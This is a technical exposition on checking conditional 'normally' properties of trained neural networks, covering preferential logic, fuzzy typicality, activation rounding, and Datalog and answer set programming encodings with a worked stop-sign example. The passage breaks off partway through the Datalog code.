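# Verifying conditional properties of trained neural networks with answer set programming and Datalog

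## Conditional properties and the logic programs that check them

A conditional property of a trained neural network is a statement about what is normally true of the inputs that the network assigns to a class. For a network that sorts photographs of faces by emotion, one example is "The clearest cases of happiness show a raised lip corner." Such a statement allows exceptions, so it still holds if the network just barely classifies a face with a level mouth as happy.

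Researchers at three Italian universities (Piemonte Orientale, Turin and Calabria) have developed two ways to test conditional properties of trained networks. One records how the network responds to a finite set of inputs and evaluates the property on that record with a program in Datalog, a rule language for finite data. The other translates the network's weights into a logical knowledge base. It then uses answer set programming (ASP), a related language whose programs can have several solutions, to decide whether the property follows for every input in a discretised space, where each number can take only finitely many values. Both methods use a notion of "normally" from an older branch of logic that was developed without neural networks in mind.

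### A network after training

A feedforward network consists of units in layers, and each unit turns several numbers into one. Giordano, Gliozzi and Theseider Dupré (2021), in *From Common Sense Reasoning to Neural Network Models through Multiple Preferences*, start from the textbook description. Unit $k$ receives signals $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by the weight of the connection it arrives on, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function $\varphi$, which typically keeps the output between 0 and 1 or between −1 and 1:

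$$y_k = \varphi\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{kj}\,x_j + b_k\Big)$$

A unit with inputs 0.8 and 0.5, weights 2 and −1, and bias −0.1 has a total of 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 1. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-u})$, converts this total $u$ into the unit's output, or activation, of about 0.73. The first layer of computing units takes the input vector (a "stimulus"), each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the network's output, often with one unit per class. Units in the computing layers before the last are called hidden units. No connection leads backwards, so a single pass computes every unit's activation.

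Training adjusts a network's weights and biases until its answers fit a set of examples. The methods here apply after training, when the weights are fixed. A check uses either the weights themselves or the activations they produce. It does not repair the network or explain how the network learned what it did.

### Strict properties and conditional ones

A strict property has the form "every input classed as C has D", and a single counterexample refutes it. That standard is right for a rule like "never open the valve above this pressure", but poor for finding out what a network has learned about a category, because categories have borderline cases. Some photograph with no visible smile will barely qualify as a happy face, and the strict property will fail because of a case that tells us little about how the network treats happiness in general. In *Towards a Conditional and Multi-preferential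 Approach to Explainability of Neural Network Models*, Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues (2022) give this as a reason to focus on typical instances, which are far from the borderline.

A conditional property has the form "normally, if C then D", and the word "normally" changes the logic. Giordano, Gliozzi and colleagues give an example in *Reasoning About Typicality in Preferential Description Logics*: a student normally pays no taxes, a student who works normally does, and a working student with children normally does not. A person can believe all three at once, even though each statement after the first adds a condition to the "if" part and reverses the conclusion.

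Strict statements do not allow exceptions. If every student pays no taxes, then working students pay none either, and adding "every working student pays taxes" implies that there are no working students. Strict statements are monotonic, meaning that extra premises never remove a conclusion. Conditionals are not monotonic, so confirming that clear cases of happiness show a raised lip corner does not establish the same for clear cases of happiness with a lowered brow, which is a new property that must be checked separately.

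### What makes a conditional true

If "normally" means "in at least nine cases out of ten", learning something we already expected can make us give up another expectation. Suppose an aviary has 100 birds, of which 90 fly and 90 sing, and the ten that cannot fly all sing. By this definition, birds there normally fly and normally sing. But only 80 of the 90 flying birds sing, a little under 89 per cent, so flying birds do not normally sing.

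Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor (1990), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, regard this as a defect. They reject full monotonicity but keep a weaker rule, Cautious Monotonicity. Under this rule, if α is reason enough to expect β and also reason enough to expect γ, then α and β together are reason enough to expect γ. They note that reading a conditional as "the probability of β given α exceeds some threshold" violates the rule.

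In place of counting they use an ordering. A preferential model contains a set of states, each a possible situation, and a relation ≺ between them, where $s \prec t$ means that $s$ is more normal than $t$. The relation is a strict partial order: no state precedes itself, and if $s \prec t$ and $t \prec u$ then $s \prec u$. The conditional "if α, normally β", which they write $\alpha \mathrel{|\!\sim} \beta$, holds in the model when every minimal α-state satisfies β. A minimal α-state is one that satisfies α and has no more normal α-state before it. (A technical condition, smoothness, guarantees that every α-state either is minimal or has a minimal one before it. Finite models always meet it.)

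A model with two states illustrates this. The first state contains a sparrow that flies, the second contains a penguin that does not, and the first is more normal. The minimal (most normal) state containing a bird is the first, so birds normally fly. The minimal state containing a penguin is the second, so penguins normally do not fly, even though every penguin in the model is a bird. Cautious Monotonicity also holds. If the most normal birds all fly and sing, they are also the most normal flying birds, so flying birds normally sing.

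Kraus and colleagues show that, given their basic rules, accepting either contraposition (from "if α, normally β" to "if not β, normally not α") or transitivity would restore monotonicity, so a logic that keeps those rules but rejects monotonicity must reject both. A reader of network checks could easily contrapose by mistake, and conclude from clear cases of happiness showing a raised lip corner that faces without one normally fall outside the class.

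The position of "normally" also matters. "If it is a penguin, it normally flies" is false, but "Normally, if it is a penguin then it flies" is defensible, because the normal bird is not a penguin and so satisfies the inner conditional trivially. Kraus and colleagues object that circumscription and default logic, two rival formalisms of the time, fail to separate these statements properly. The distinction matters for networks with several classes, where most inputs lie outside any given class, because a test of the second kind could pass merely because the class is rare. Under the preferential definition, a test covers the most normal cases inside the class, however unusual the class is overall.

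Lehmann and Magidor (1992), in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, also require states to fall into levels, with each state more normal than any state on a higher level. These ranked models satisfy an additional rule, Rational Monotonicity, which preserves a conclusion when an irrelevant condition is added. For example, if students normally pay no taxes, and it is not the case that students normally dislike sport, then students who like sport normally pay no taxes. Ranked models suit networks well because activations are numbers, which can be used directly to sort inputs into levels.

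### The typicality operator

Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor worked with whole propositions, but statements about a network's classes fit more naturally into a description logic. Description logics are a family of languages for classes of things, called concepts, and the inclusions between them. In these languages, C ⊑ D means "every C is a D", ⊓ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

Giordano, Gliozzi and colleagues (2007), in *Preferential description logics*, extended one of these languages with a typicality operator, T, which picks out the most typical instances of a concept. The tax example then begins

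T(Student) ⊑ ¬TaxPayer
T(Student ⊓ Worker) ⊑ TaxPayer

and an inclusion of the form T(C) ⊑ D is the counterpart of the conditional $C \mathrel{|\!\sim} D$. The ordering now runs over individuals instead of states. As Giordano, Gliozzi and colleagues (2013), in *On Rational Closure in Description Logics of Typicality*, define it, an individual belongs to T(C) when it is a C and no other C is more typical. For ranked models they also give a handy equivalent. Write the rank of a concept as the lowest level on which it has an instance. Then, for a C that has instances, T(C) ⊑ D holds exactly when the rank of C ⊓ D is lower than the rank of C ⊓ ¬D. In other words, the first C that lacks D turns up strictly later than the first C that has it. Exceptions can be as numerous as one likes, so long as none of them is among the most typical cases. By the same token a single exception on the lowest level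 is enough to sink the property. A conditional property is tolerant about borderline cases and quite strict about central ones.

Alviano and colleagues give each concept its own typicality ordering, because a single ordering would be too crude for a network with several classes. In their example, one of two animals is more typical as a horse and the other is more typical as a zebra. For a network, each concept's ordering comes from the activations of the corresponding unit. Since activations are matters of degree, the property being tested usually includes a threshold too. It is written T(C) ⊑ D ≥ α, which means that the most typical instances of C belong to D to degree at least α.

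### Datalog

A Datalog program contains facts and rules. A rule `head :- body.` means that the head holds whenever everything in the body holds, and capital letters stand for variables. This one concerns one-way roads:

```
reach(X,Y) :- road(X,Y).
reach(X,Z) :- reach(X,Y), road(Y,Z).
cut_off(X,Y) :- town(X), town(Y), not reach(X,Y).
```

Suppose the facts list three towns, `a`, `b` and `c`, with a road from `a` to `b` and another from `b` to `c`. A Datalog engine works from the facts upwards. The first rule yields `reach(a,b)` and `reach(b,c)`, the second adds `reach(a,c)`, and after that neither rule produces anything new. The third rule then lists the ordered pairs with no route between them, six out of nine. (Each town counts as cut off from itself, since no road leads back.)

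If a program contains no `not`, the engine derives the same set of facts whatever order it applies the rules in, because it only ever adds facts and there are finitely many to derive. With negation, the order matters. `not reach(X,Y)` means that no rule derives `reach(X,Y)`, so an engine that applied the third rule too early would wrongly conclude that `c` is cut off from `a`. Stratified programs avoid this problem. A program is stratified if its predicates can be arranged in layers so that each rule uses `not` only on predicates from lower layers. Here `reach` is in the lower layer and `cut_off` in the upper one. The engine finishes each layer before starting the next, so it has derived all the facts for a predicate before it evaluates a `not` on it, and the program again has exactly one intended model.

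Alviano and colleagues report that the Datalog check for networks relies on a somewhat looser condition, weak stratification. A standard illustration is a game in which a player who cannot move loses:

```
win(X) :- move(X,Y), not win(Y).
```

A position is winning if some move from it leads to a position that is not winning for the opponent. The predicates cannot be layered, because `win` depends on its own negation. But if play can never return to an earlier position, the program still has a single model, which one can find by settling the final positions first and working backwards. Having a single model makes Datalog suitable for checking a property against a record, because the program can compute the answer without searching through alternatives.

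### Answer set programming

ASP keeps the notation and drops the requirement of layers. Consider:

```
tea :- not coffee.
coffee :- not tea.
```

Neither rule can be evaluated first, because each depends on the result of the other. The program has two answer sets, one containing only `tea` and the other only `coffee`. The test for an answer set removes every rule with a `not` condition that the candidate set contradicts, deletes the remaining `not` conditions, and derives what follows from the rules that are left. The candidate is an answer set if it equals the result. For the set with only `tea`, the test removes the second rule and reduces the first to the fact `tea`, so the result matches. The set with both drinks fails because both rules are removed and nothing follows. The empty set also fails, since both rules stay and both drinks follow.

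In practice programmers rarely write such loops. They use choice rules, which open up alternatives, and constraints, which are rules with an empty head and eliminate every answer set that satisfies their body. A seating plan needs one of each:

```
guest(ann). guest(bo). guest(cy).
1 { table(G,1); table(G,2) } 1 :- guest(G).
:- table(ann,T), table(bo,T).
```

The second line is a choice rule that puts each guest at exactly one of two tables, which allows eight plans. The third is a constraint that prevents Ann and Bo from sharing a table, which leaves four plans, each of them an answer set. Before it searches, an ASP system replaces the variables with all relevant constants, a step called grounding. Here, grounding turns the choice rule into three variable-free rules, one for each guest. With large domains, this step alone can exhaust a computer's memory.

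A solver can also show what all the plans have in common. With Ann and Bo at different tables and only two tables in the room, Cy must sit with one of them. Adding one constraint that forbids Cy from sitting with Ann and another that forbids Cy from sitting with Bo leaves the program with no answer set, which confirms that the claim holds in all four plans. ASP systems also accept preferences, and then return only the answer sets that score best. Reasoning about typicality requires this because only the highest-ranking members of a class count as typical.

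Clingo, a widely used ASP system, also handles ordinary Datalog, and Alviano and colleagues used it as their Datalog engine. The two checks on networks therefore differ more in the question being asked than in the software used.

### Model checking and entailment

Lehmann and Magidor distinguish model checking from entailment. Model checking determines whether a particular model satisfies a conditional, which requires only finding and inspecting the model's minimal states. A knowledge base, which is a set of accepted conditionals, entails a further conditional exactly when that conditional holds in every preferential model of the knowledge base. In the seating plan example, model checking inspects one finished plan, while entailment concerns every plan the rules permit.

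When model checking is applied to a neural network, the model is a table of recorded activations. The model's individuals are the stimuli presented to the network, and an activation gives the degree to which a stimulus belongs to a concept. Alviano and colleagues point out that the table needs only the units the property mentions, so it can omit thousands of hidden units when the property concerns only inputs and one output class. The check also does not depend on how the network computes its activations. The same group has applied it to self-organising maps, a quite different kind of network, using distances from a learned category in place of activations.

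To check entailment, Giordano and Theseider Dupré start from the network's weights. In *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks*, they treat the network as a knowledge base and use a solver to generate answer sets that represent its models. They select the answer sets in which a designated individual belongs to C to the highest degree, and test whether it also belongs to D in those sets. The computation involves every unit, including hidden ones, because each unit's value constrains the next. The translation is specific to multilayer feedforward networks, and Alviano and colleagues leave open whether other architectures allow one.

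What a knowledge base entails depends on which models are admissible, and in the classical setting it entails disappointingly little. Lehmann and Magidor observe that "if p and r, normally q" does not follow from "if p, normally q" alone, even when r is irrelevant, because some model treats r as an exception. They also prove that admitting only ranked models leaves the entailed conditionals unchanged. Much of the later work, including the 2013 paper by Giordano and colleagues, narrows the admissible models further, to those that treat every individual as being as normal as the knowledge base allows. A feedforward network leaves far less undetermined, because only the input can vary. Once the input is given, the weights, biases and activation functions determine the value of every unit.

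A strict property that holds for all inputs also holds for any sample of them, so a counterexample in the sample refutes the general claim. A conditional property, however, can fail on the recorded stimuli and hold over the whole input space, or the other way round, because the most typical members of a sample may not be especially typical of the whole class. In an aviary that holds only penguins, for example, the most normal birds present do not fly, but that is no evidence against the claim that birds normally fly. The result of checking a conditional on recorded stimuli therefore depends on which stimuli were recorded.

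"Model checking" here means evaluating a statement in one finite interpretation. In hardware and software verification, the term usually means exploring a transition system, a map of how a machine moves from state to state, to test a formula of temporal logic such as "every request eventually receives a reply". The checks described here involve no transitions or temporal operators, but Alviano and colleagues mention a temporal extension, which would describe a network's transient behaviour, as future work.

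## How activations determine the typical cases of a class

Both methods rank inputs by the activation of a class's unit and treat the highest-ranked ones as the typical cases. Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2020) developed this approach for multilayer networks in *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics*. They had earlier tried a similar idea on self-organising maps with Valentina Gliozzi.

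### From units to concepts

The construction starts from a finite set of stimuli, written Δ, which might be the network's test set. One then picks the units that matter for the property and gives each a concept name, so that unit $k$ becomes concept $C_k$. The degree to which a stimulus $x$ belongs to $C_k$ is the unit's activation on $x$:

$$C_k(x) = y_k(x)$$

*Model Checking Verification of MultiLayer Perceptrons in Datalog* (Bartoli, Botta and colleagues, 2022) assumes that activations lie between 0 and 1, so a unit with a wider range would need rescaling first.

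Most useful properties connect an output unit with input units, because people know what those units stand for. Hidden units can have concept names too, but their meaning is usually unknown. Giordano and Theseider Dupré mention an exception, Geoffrey Hinton's network for family relationships, which takes a person and a relationship as input and outputs a second person. Some of its hidden units are known to encode the age of each person, so the property "normally, the husband of an old person is old" can be written as T(Old₁ ⊓ Husband) ⊑ Old₂, where Husband is an input unit and Old₁ and Old₂ are hidden units.

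### Combining degrees

A concept such as "stop sign that is not faded" has no unit of its own, so its degree must be computed from the degrees of its parts. Fuzzy logic, in which statements can be true to a degree, has several sets of rules for this, two of which are relevant here. In the table, $a$ is the degree of an input in C and $b$ is its degree in D.

| | Gödel | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|
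| C ⊓ D ("and") | min(a, b) | max(a + b − 1, 0) |
| C ⊔ D ("or") | max(a, b) | min(a + b, 1) |
| ¬C ("not") | 1 if a = 0, otherwise 0 | 1 − a |
| a ▷ b ("if a then b") | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b | min(1 − a + b, 1) |

Suppose an input is red to degree 3/5 and octagonal to degree 3/5. It is "red and octagonal" to degree 3/5 under Gödel's rules, but only to degree 1/5 under Łukasiewicz's, which add together the two shortfalls from 1.

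Gödel's negation is too coarse for activations, since an input that is red to degree 0.01 would be "not red" to degree 0. Bartoli and colleagues keep his other rules but define the negation of a degree a as 1 − a. This negation is involutive, so applying it twice gives back the original degree. The examples below use the same combination.

An inclusion C ⊑ D also has a degree of truth, which is the worst value of "if C then D" over all the stimuli:

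$$(C \sqsubseteq D) = \min_{x \in \Delta}\big(C(x) \rhd D(x)\big)$$

The property C ⊑ D ≥ α holds when this minimum is at least α.

### The typical elements

Stimulus $x$ is more typical of C than $y$ when it belongs to C to a higher degree:

$$x \prec_C y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad C(x) > C(y)$$

The typical C-elements are the stimuli at the top of this order, provided that their degree is above 0. In the 2022 papers T(C) is crisp, which means that it takes only the values 0 and 1:

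$$T(C)(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C(x) > 0 \text{ and no } y \text{ in } \Delta \text{ has } C(y) > C(x)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The value of a typicality inclusion T(C) ⊑ D is the lowest degree in D among the typical C-elements. Under both sets of rules, 0 ▷ b equals 1 and 1 ▷ b equals b, so stimuli outside T(C) never lower the minimum, and each typical one contributes its degree in D. If every stimulus has degree 0 in C, there are no typical elements and the inclusion holds vacuously, with value 1.

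The fuzzy semantics orders stimuli for a compound concept in the same way, by their degrees of membership in that concept. This improves on a two-valued version in the 2020 paper, where a stimulus belongs to a concept if the unit's activation is not zero (the paper mentions 0.5 as another possible boundary) and the activations serve only to order the stimuli. In that version, separate orders for students and employees do not determine an order for employed students, because Tom may be the more typical student and Bob the more typical employee. Giordano and Theseider Dupré combined the separate orders into a global one, in which $x$ comes before $y$ if it is at least as typical in every chosen respect and more typical in at least one. Neither Tom nor Bob comes before the other in that order, so both can count as typical employed students. Giordano and Theseider Dupré add that comparing all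 pairs of stimuli may be hard when Δ is large.

Using degrees resolves the conflict. Suppose Tom is a student to degree 0.9 and an employee to degree 0.2, while Bob is a student to degree 0.6 and an employee to degree 0.7. Then Tom is an employed student to degree 0.2 and Bob to degree 0.6, so Bob is the more typical employed student.

### Rounding the activations

Entailment in fuzzy description logics is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can answer every question about what a fuzzy knowledge base implies. Giordano and Theseider Dupré therefore moved to a version with finitely many degrees, and the check on recorded activations uses the same scale. The truth space $C_n$ contains the n + 1 values 0, 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1, and each activation $v$ goes to the nearest of them:

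$$[v]_n = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } v \le \frac{1}{2n}\\[2pt] \frac{i}{n} & \text{if } \frac{2i-1}{2n} < v \le \frac{2i+1}{2n},\ \ 0<i<n\\[2pt] 1 & \text{if } v > \frac{2n-1}{2n}\end{cases}$$

With n = 5 the cut points are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and an activation exactly on a cut point goes down. When the check uses recorded activations, the network has already computed them exactly, so each number is rounded only once. (When the check uses the weights, rounding errors can pass from layer to layer.)

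### An example with stop signs

Suppose a network for road signs has a unit S for stop signs and units R, G and F for red, octagonal and faded. The table gives their activations on five photographs, with the rounded values for n = 5 after each arrow.

| | S (stop sign) | R (red) | G (octagonal) | F (faded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.97 → 1 | 0.93 → 1 | 0.95 → 1 | 0.02 → 0 |
| x2 | 0.92 → 1 | 0.64 → 3/5 | 0.98 → 1 | 0.15 → 1/5 |
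| x3 | 0.81 → 4/5 | 0.22 → 1/5 | 0.96 → 1 | 0.95 → 1 |
| x4 | 0.35 → 2/5 | 0.91 → 1 | 0.06 → 0 | 0.04 → 0 |
| x5 | 0.03 → 0 | 0.12 → 1/5 | 0.08 → 0 | 0.60 → 3/5 |

**T(S) ⊑ R ≥ 3/5 holds.** After rounding, the highest degree of S is 1, and x1 and x2 both reach it. Of these, x1 is red to degree 1 and x2 to degree 3/5. The lower degree, 3/5, equals the threshold.

**The strict property S ⊑ R has value 1/5.** This property covers every photograph, including x3, a faded stop sign. For x3, "if 4/5 then 1/5" has value 1/5 under Gödel's rule, and no other photograph gives a lower value. (Łukasiewicz's rule gives 2/5 because it accounts for x3 being only partly a stop sign.) The strict property therefore fails at the threshold that the conditional one meets.

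**T(S ⊓ F) ⊑ R ≥ 3/5 fails.** The degree of "faded stop sign" is the smaller of the degrees of S and F, which is 1/5 for x2, 4/5 for x3 and 0 for the rest. The only typical faded stop sign is therefore x3, which is red to degree 1/5. Adding a condition reverses the conclusion, as it did for students who work.

Rounding can change a result by changing which individuals count as typical. On the raw activations, x1 is the only typical stop sign, since its 0.97 is greater than x2's 0.92. It is red to degree 0.93, so T(S) ⊑ R ≥ 4/5 holds. After rounding, x2 ties with x1 and also counts as typical, so its redness of 3/5 becomes the minimum and the property fails. The failure comes from treating 0.92 and 0.97 as equal, not from an error in measuring redness, because x2 falls short of 4/5 on the raw activations as well.

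For a concept with its own unit, rounding can add typical cases but cannot remove any as long as the top degree stays above 0, because inputs that tie before rounding also tie after it. If the highest activation in the record is 0.1 or less, all the activations round to 0 when n = 5, and every property of the form T(C) ⊑ D holds vacuously. Rounding can also change whether a typical case satisfies D, in either direction. For example, a typical stop sign with a redness of 0.75 would fail a threshold of 4/5 before rounding but pass it afterward.

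The choice of n therefore determines how many cases count as typical. With n = 10, x2's activation for stop sign rounds to 9/10, so x2 is no longer typical and T(S) ⊑ R ≥ 4/5 holds again. With n = 1, any activation above 0.5 becomes 1 and the rest become 0, so all members of a class are equally typical. The conditional property then coincides with the strict one, which fails because of x3. As n grows, the typical cases shrink back to those of the raw activations. A reported result is incomplete without n, which is part of the definition of "normally".

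### Crisp and graded typicality

Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2023), in *Complexity and scalability of defeasible reasoning in many-valued weighted knowledge bases*, changed the definition of T(C). The same stimuli are typical as before, but each now keeps its degree in C instead of receiving a 1:

$$T(C)(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if some } y \text{ in } \Delta \text{ has } C(y) > C(x)\\ C(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

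They mention the change in a footnote and call it slight. When the top degree of C is 1, as it is for S after rounding, the two definitions give the same results. The results can differ when the network has no clear case of the class. Suppose the highest-scoring yield sign in a record has degree 0.4, and the same photograph is triangular to degree 0.4. The property to check is T(Yield) ⊑ Triangular ≥ 0.8. Under the crisp definition, the photograph counts as a typical yield sign to degree 1, so the inclusion has value 1 ▷ 0.4 = 0.4 and the property fails. Under the graded definition, it counts to degree 0.4, so the value is 0.4 ▷ 0.4 = 1 and the property holds.

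With Gödel's implication, the graded and crisp tests can give different results only if the threshold α is higher than the top degree of C. The graded inclusion holds when each typical element belongs to D to degree at least α, or at least as much as it belongs to C. If α is no higher than the top degree, any typical element that meets the second condition also meets the first, so the graded test reduces to the crisp one. If α is higher, the graded test is more lenient.

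The crisp definition means "the most typical instances of C belong to D to degree at least α". The graded definition is closer to "the most typical instances of C are as much D as they are C", which is weak evidence when those instances barely belong to C. Anyone comparing results from 2022 with later ones should check the top degree of the class before attributing a changed result to a change in the network.

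### Which laws of "normally" survive

Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor proposed their postulates for statements that are either true or false. In *On the KLM properties of a fuzzy DL with Typicality*, Giordano (2021) asked which of them still hold when membership has degrees and T(C) is crisp. The answer depends on how strictly "normally, if A then C" is read. A strong reading requires T(A) ⊑ C ≥ 1, so that typical A-elements belong fully to C, while a weak reading requires only T(A) ⊑ C > 0. The results below are for Gödel logic and Zadeh logic, which both use the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or".

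| Postulate | Strong reading (≥ 1) | Weak reading (> 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity: typical A's are A's | fails | holds |
| Left Logical Equivalence: equivalent concepts have the same typical properties | holds | holds |
| Right Weakening: if typical A's are C's and every C is a D, then typical A's are D's | holds | holds |
| And: if typical A's are C's and are D's, then they are C ⊓ D | holds | holds |
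| Or: if typical A's and typical B's are C's, then so are typical (A ⊔ B)'s | holds | holds |
| Cautious Monotonicity: if typical A's are C's and are D's, then typical (A ⊓ D)'s are C's | holds | fails |

Reflexivity fails under the strong reading because the best example of a class may belong to it to a degree below 1, as with the yield sign above. Giordano left open whether a typicality operator that is not crisp would do better. The graded definition removes this failure if the implication is Gödel's, because a typical element has the same degree in T(C) as in C, and a ▷ a is always 1.

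Under the strong reading, the Or postulate also fails in Łukasiewicz logic and Product logic (which multiplies degrees for "and"). In Łukasiewicz logic, an input that belongs to both A and B to degree 3/5 belongs to A ⊔ B to degree 1. It is therefore more typical of A ⊔ B than the most typical A and the most typical B in the record if each of those belongs to its own class to degree 4/5 and to the other to degree 0. The most typical member of A ⊔ B can thus be typical of neither A nor B, and have none of the properties that their typical members share.

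The failure of Cautious Monotonicity matters more, because this rule is why Kraus and colleagues preferred an ordering to a count of cases. In the stop-sign table, the typical stop sign is x1, and the raw activation of F on x1 is 0.02, so it is faded to a degree above 0. But the typical faded stop sign is x3, and if its redness were 0 instead of 0.22, the rule would fail. Giordano shows that a weaker version holds in Gödel and Zadeh logic: if typical A's are D's to degree 1 and C's to a degree above 0, then typical (A ⊓ D)'s are C's to a degree above 0.

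Checks on networks mostly use thresholds between these extremes, such as 3/5, and the rule can fail there too. Suppose photograph p is a stop sign to degree 1, octagonal to degree 3/5 and red to degree 1, while photograph q is a stop sign to degree 4/5, octagonal to degree 4/5 and red to degree 0. The only typical stop sign is p, so typical stop signs are both octagonal and red to at least degree 3/5. But "octagonal stop sign" has degree 3/5 for p and 4/5 for q, so the only typical octagonal stop sign is q, which is not red at all. Confirming that typical stop signs are octagonal and red therefore does not establish that typical octagonal stop signs are red, which needs a separate check.

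Rational Monotonicity also fails, as Giordano notes. This rule keeps a conclusion about typical cases when a condition is added, unless typical cases lack that condition. Activations sort the stimuli into levels, as in a ranked model, but a ranked model satisfies the rule because it has one order for everything, whereas here S ⊓ F has a different order from S. If x2 in the table were fully red, typical stop signs would be red to degree 1, and it would be false that they are unfaded to degree 1, since x2 is slightly faded. The rule would then require typical faded stop signs to be red to degree 1, but x3 is a typical faded stop sign and is not red to that degree.

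### Does a high activation mean a typical case?

The postulates describe how an ordering behaves, so satisfying them does not show that the ordering ranks inputs by typicality. Random numbers in place of the activations would satisfy the same postulates. The argument for treating activation as typicality must rest on how networks represent categories, and it was stronger for the kind of network the group first studied.

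A self-organising map is a grid of units, each holding a vector of the same length as an input. During training, the unit whose vector lies closest to an input is its best-matching unit, and the training rule moves that unit's vector and those of its neighbours towards the input. Similar inputs end up with nearby units. The map then represents a category C by the best-matching units of its known members, a set written $BMU_C$. Gliozzi and Plunkett, who used such maps to model how people generalise categories, measured how far a new input $y$ is from a category relative to the category's own spread:

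$$rd(y,C) = \frac{\min \lVert y - BMU_C\rVert}{\max_{x\in C}\lVert x - BMU_x\rVert}$$

The numerator is the distance from $y$ to the nearest unit of the category, and the denominator is the largest distance between a known member and its own best-matching unit. The map extends the category to $y$ with degree $e^{-rd(y,C)}$. An input at distance 2 from a loose category, whose worst-matched member is at distance 4, has a relative distance of 0.5 and a degree of about 0.61. An input at the same distance from a tight category, whose worst-matched member is at distance 1, has a relative distance of 2 and a degree of about 0.14.

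Giordano, Gliozzi and Theseider Dupré first used relative distance to order stimuli by typicality in *On a plausible concept-wise multipreference semantics and its relations with self-organising maps* (2020). In *A conditional, a fuzzy and a probabilistic interpretation of self-organising maps* (2021), they also used $e^{-rd}$ as the degree of membership. They point out that the vectors of the best-matching units, treated as stimuli, are among the most typical members of their category because their relative distance is 0. Typicality decreases with distance from these learned prototypes in every direction.

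A unit in a feedforward network need not have such a centre. If a sigmoid unit has weights of 2 and −1 and its inputs lie between 0 and 1, its activation is highest when the first input is 1 and the second is 0, even if most members of the class in the training set looked quite different. Such a unit ranks an exaggerated example above an ordinary one. This is harmless when the aim is to avoid borderline cases, because exaggerated examples are far from the borderline. But it makes "the clearest cases of happiness" a safer translation of T(happiness) than "the most usual cases of happiness".

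Saturation weakens the ordering among clear cases. A sigmoid unit with a total of 8 has an activation of about 0.9997, so a larger total can barely raise it. In 32-bit arithmetic, totals of 20 and 30 both give exactly 1, so the two inputs tie even without further rounding. Softmax, a common final step in classifiers, converts the totals of all the output units into positive numbers that add up to 1. Only the gaps between the totals affect the result, so totals of 9, 2 and 1 give the same outputs as totals of 2, −5 and −6. An input that fits a class poorly can therefore still score close to 1 for it if the input fits the other classes much worse.

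Many cases can tie as the most typical. When Bartoli and colleagues tested a softmax network for facial expressions with n = 5, 255 of the 1,194 test images counted as typical cases of happiness, including every image whose output for happiness was above 0.9. A tie this large makes the result depend less on any one image, but "typical" then covers more than a fifth of the test set. It also brings the conditional property closer to the strict one, because each additional typical case could be a counterexample.

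When no inputs tie for the highest activation, a single input can determine a property's value. Suppose the stop-sign table had a sixth photograph, badly exposed, with an activation of 0.99 for S and 0.05 for R. On the raw numbers, it would be the only typical stop sign, and the value of T(S) ⊑ R would drop from 0.93 to 0.05. Rounding wouldn't prevent this kind of drop, because the new photograph would tie with x1 and x2 for the highest activation and lower the minimum to 0. Adding a thousand ordinary red stop signs wouldn't help either. An outlier can also make a property hold by displacing the typical cases that would have refuted it.

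The most typical cases of a class may also belong to it only to a low degree. In the original table, the only typical "stop sign that is not octagonal" is x4, to degree 2/5, so T(S ⊓ ¬G) ⊑ R holds with value 1. This result depends on one photograph whose activation for stop signs is 0.35. If membership began at 0.5, the alternative boundary in the 2020 paper, x4 would not count as a stop sign and the record would contain no such case. Readers should therefore check the typical cases themselves and their degree in the class, as well as the number of typical cases, which Bartoli and colleagues report beside each property they test.

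## Checking a property on recorded inputs with Datalog

Checking a conditional property on recorded inputs means finding the typical elements of the class and then testing whether each has the property. Giordano and Theseider Dupré described this two-step check in 2020, and Bartoli and colleagues wrote it as a Datalog program in 2022. One part of the program contains the recorded activations, and the other evaluates the properties the user writes.

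### From activations to facts

A preprocessing step presents each stimulus to the network, reads the activations of the units of interest and rounds them to the truth space $C_n$. It then multiplies each value by n, so that 3/5 becomes 3 when n = 5, because Clingo computes only with whole numbers. The result is one fact per stimulus, with the stimulus's number first and its degrees after it. For the five photographs of road signs, with the units S, R, G and F in that order, the facts are:

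```
individual(1, 5, 5, 5, 0).
individual(2, 5, 3, 5, 1).
individual(3, 4, 1, 5, 5).
individual(4, 2, 5, 0, 0).
individual(5, 0, 1, 0, 3).
```

The fourth fact means that x4 is a stop sign to degree 2/5, fully red, and neither octagonal nor faded. The program receives nothing else from the network, so it contains no weights or activation functions.

A few rules then split each fact into statements, each about one stimulus and one concept. An underscore stands for a value that the rule ignores.

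```
#const n = 5.
val(0..n).
ind(X) :- individual(X,_,_,_,_).
inst(X,s,V) :- val(V), individual(X,V,_,_,_).
inst(X,r,V) :- val(V), individual(X,_,V,_,_).
```

Two more rules of the same kind cover `g` and `f`. From the third fact, the engine derives `inst(3,s,4)`, which means that x3 is a stop sign to degree 4/5.

### Evaluating the property

The user writes a property as a nested term. T(S) ⊑ R becomes `impl(t(s),r)`, and a `formula` fact gives it a name and a threshold, again multiplied by n:

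```
formula(q1, impl(t(s),r), 4).
```

Nested terms are risky in a language that derives everything it can. A rule that computes the degree of `and(A,B)` for any A and B would produce a value for `and(s,r)`, then for `and(and(s,r),r)`, and so on without end. The predicate `conc` prevents this by listing the concepts that the engine may evaluate, which are the user's formulas and their parts:

```
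conc(C) :- formula(Name,C,Val).
conc(A) :- conc(impl(A,B)).
conc(B) :- conc(impl(A,B)).
conc(A) :- conc(t(A)).
```

Each of the last three rules breaks a term into smaller terms, so the list is finite and grounding terminates. For `q1`, the list contains the whole formula, `t(s)`, `s` and `r`. Conjunction, disjunction and negation need similar rules.

The predicate `eval` gives the degree of each listed concept for each stimulus. Bartoli and colleagues print the rule for conjunction, and the rules for single units and for implication follow the same pattern:

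```
eval(A,X,V) :- conc(A), inst(X,A,V).
eval(and(A,B),X,V) :- conc(and(A,B)),
    eval(A,X,V1), eval(B,X,V2), min(V1,V2,V).
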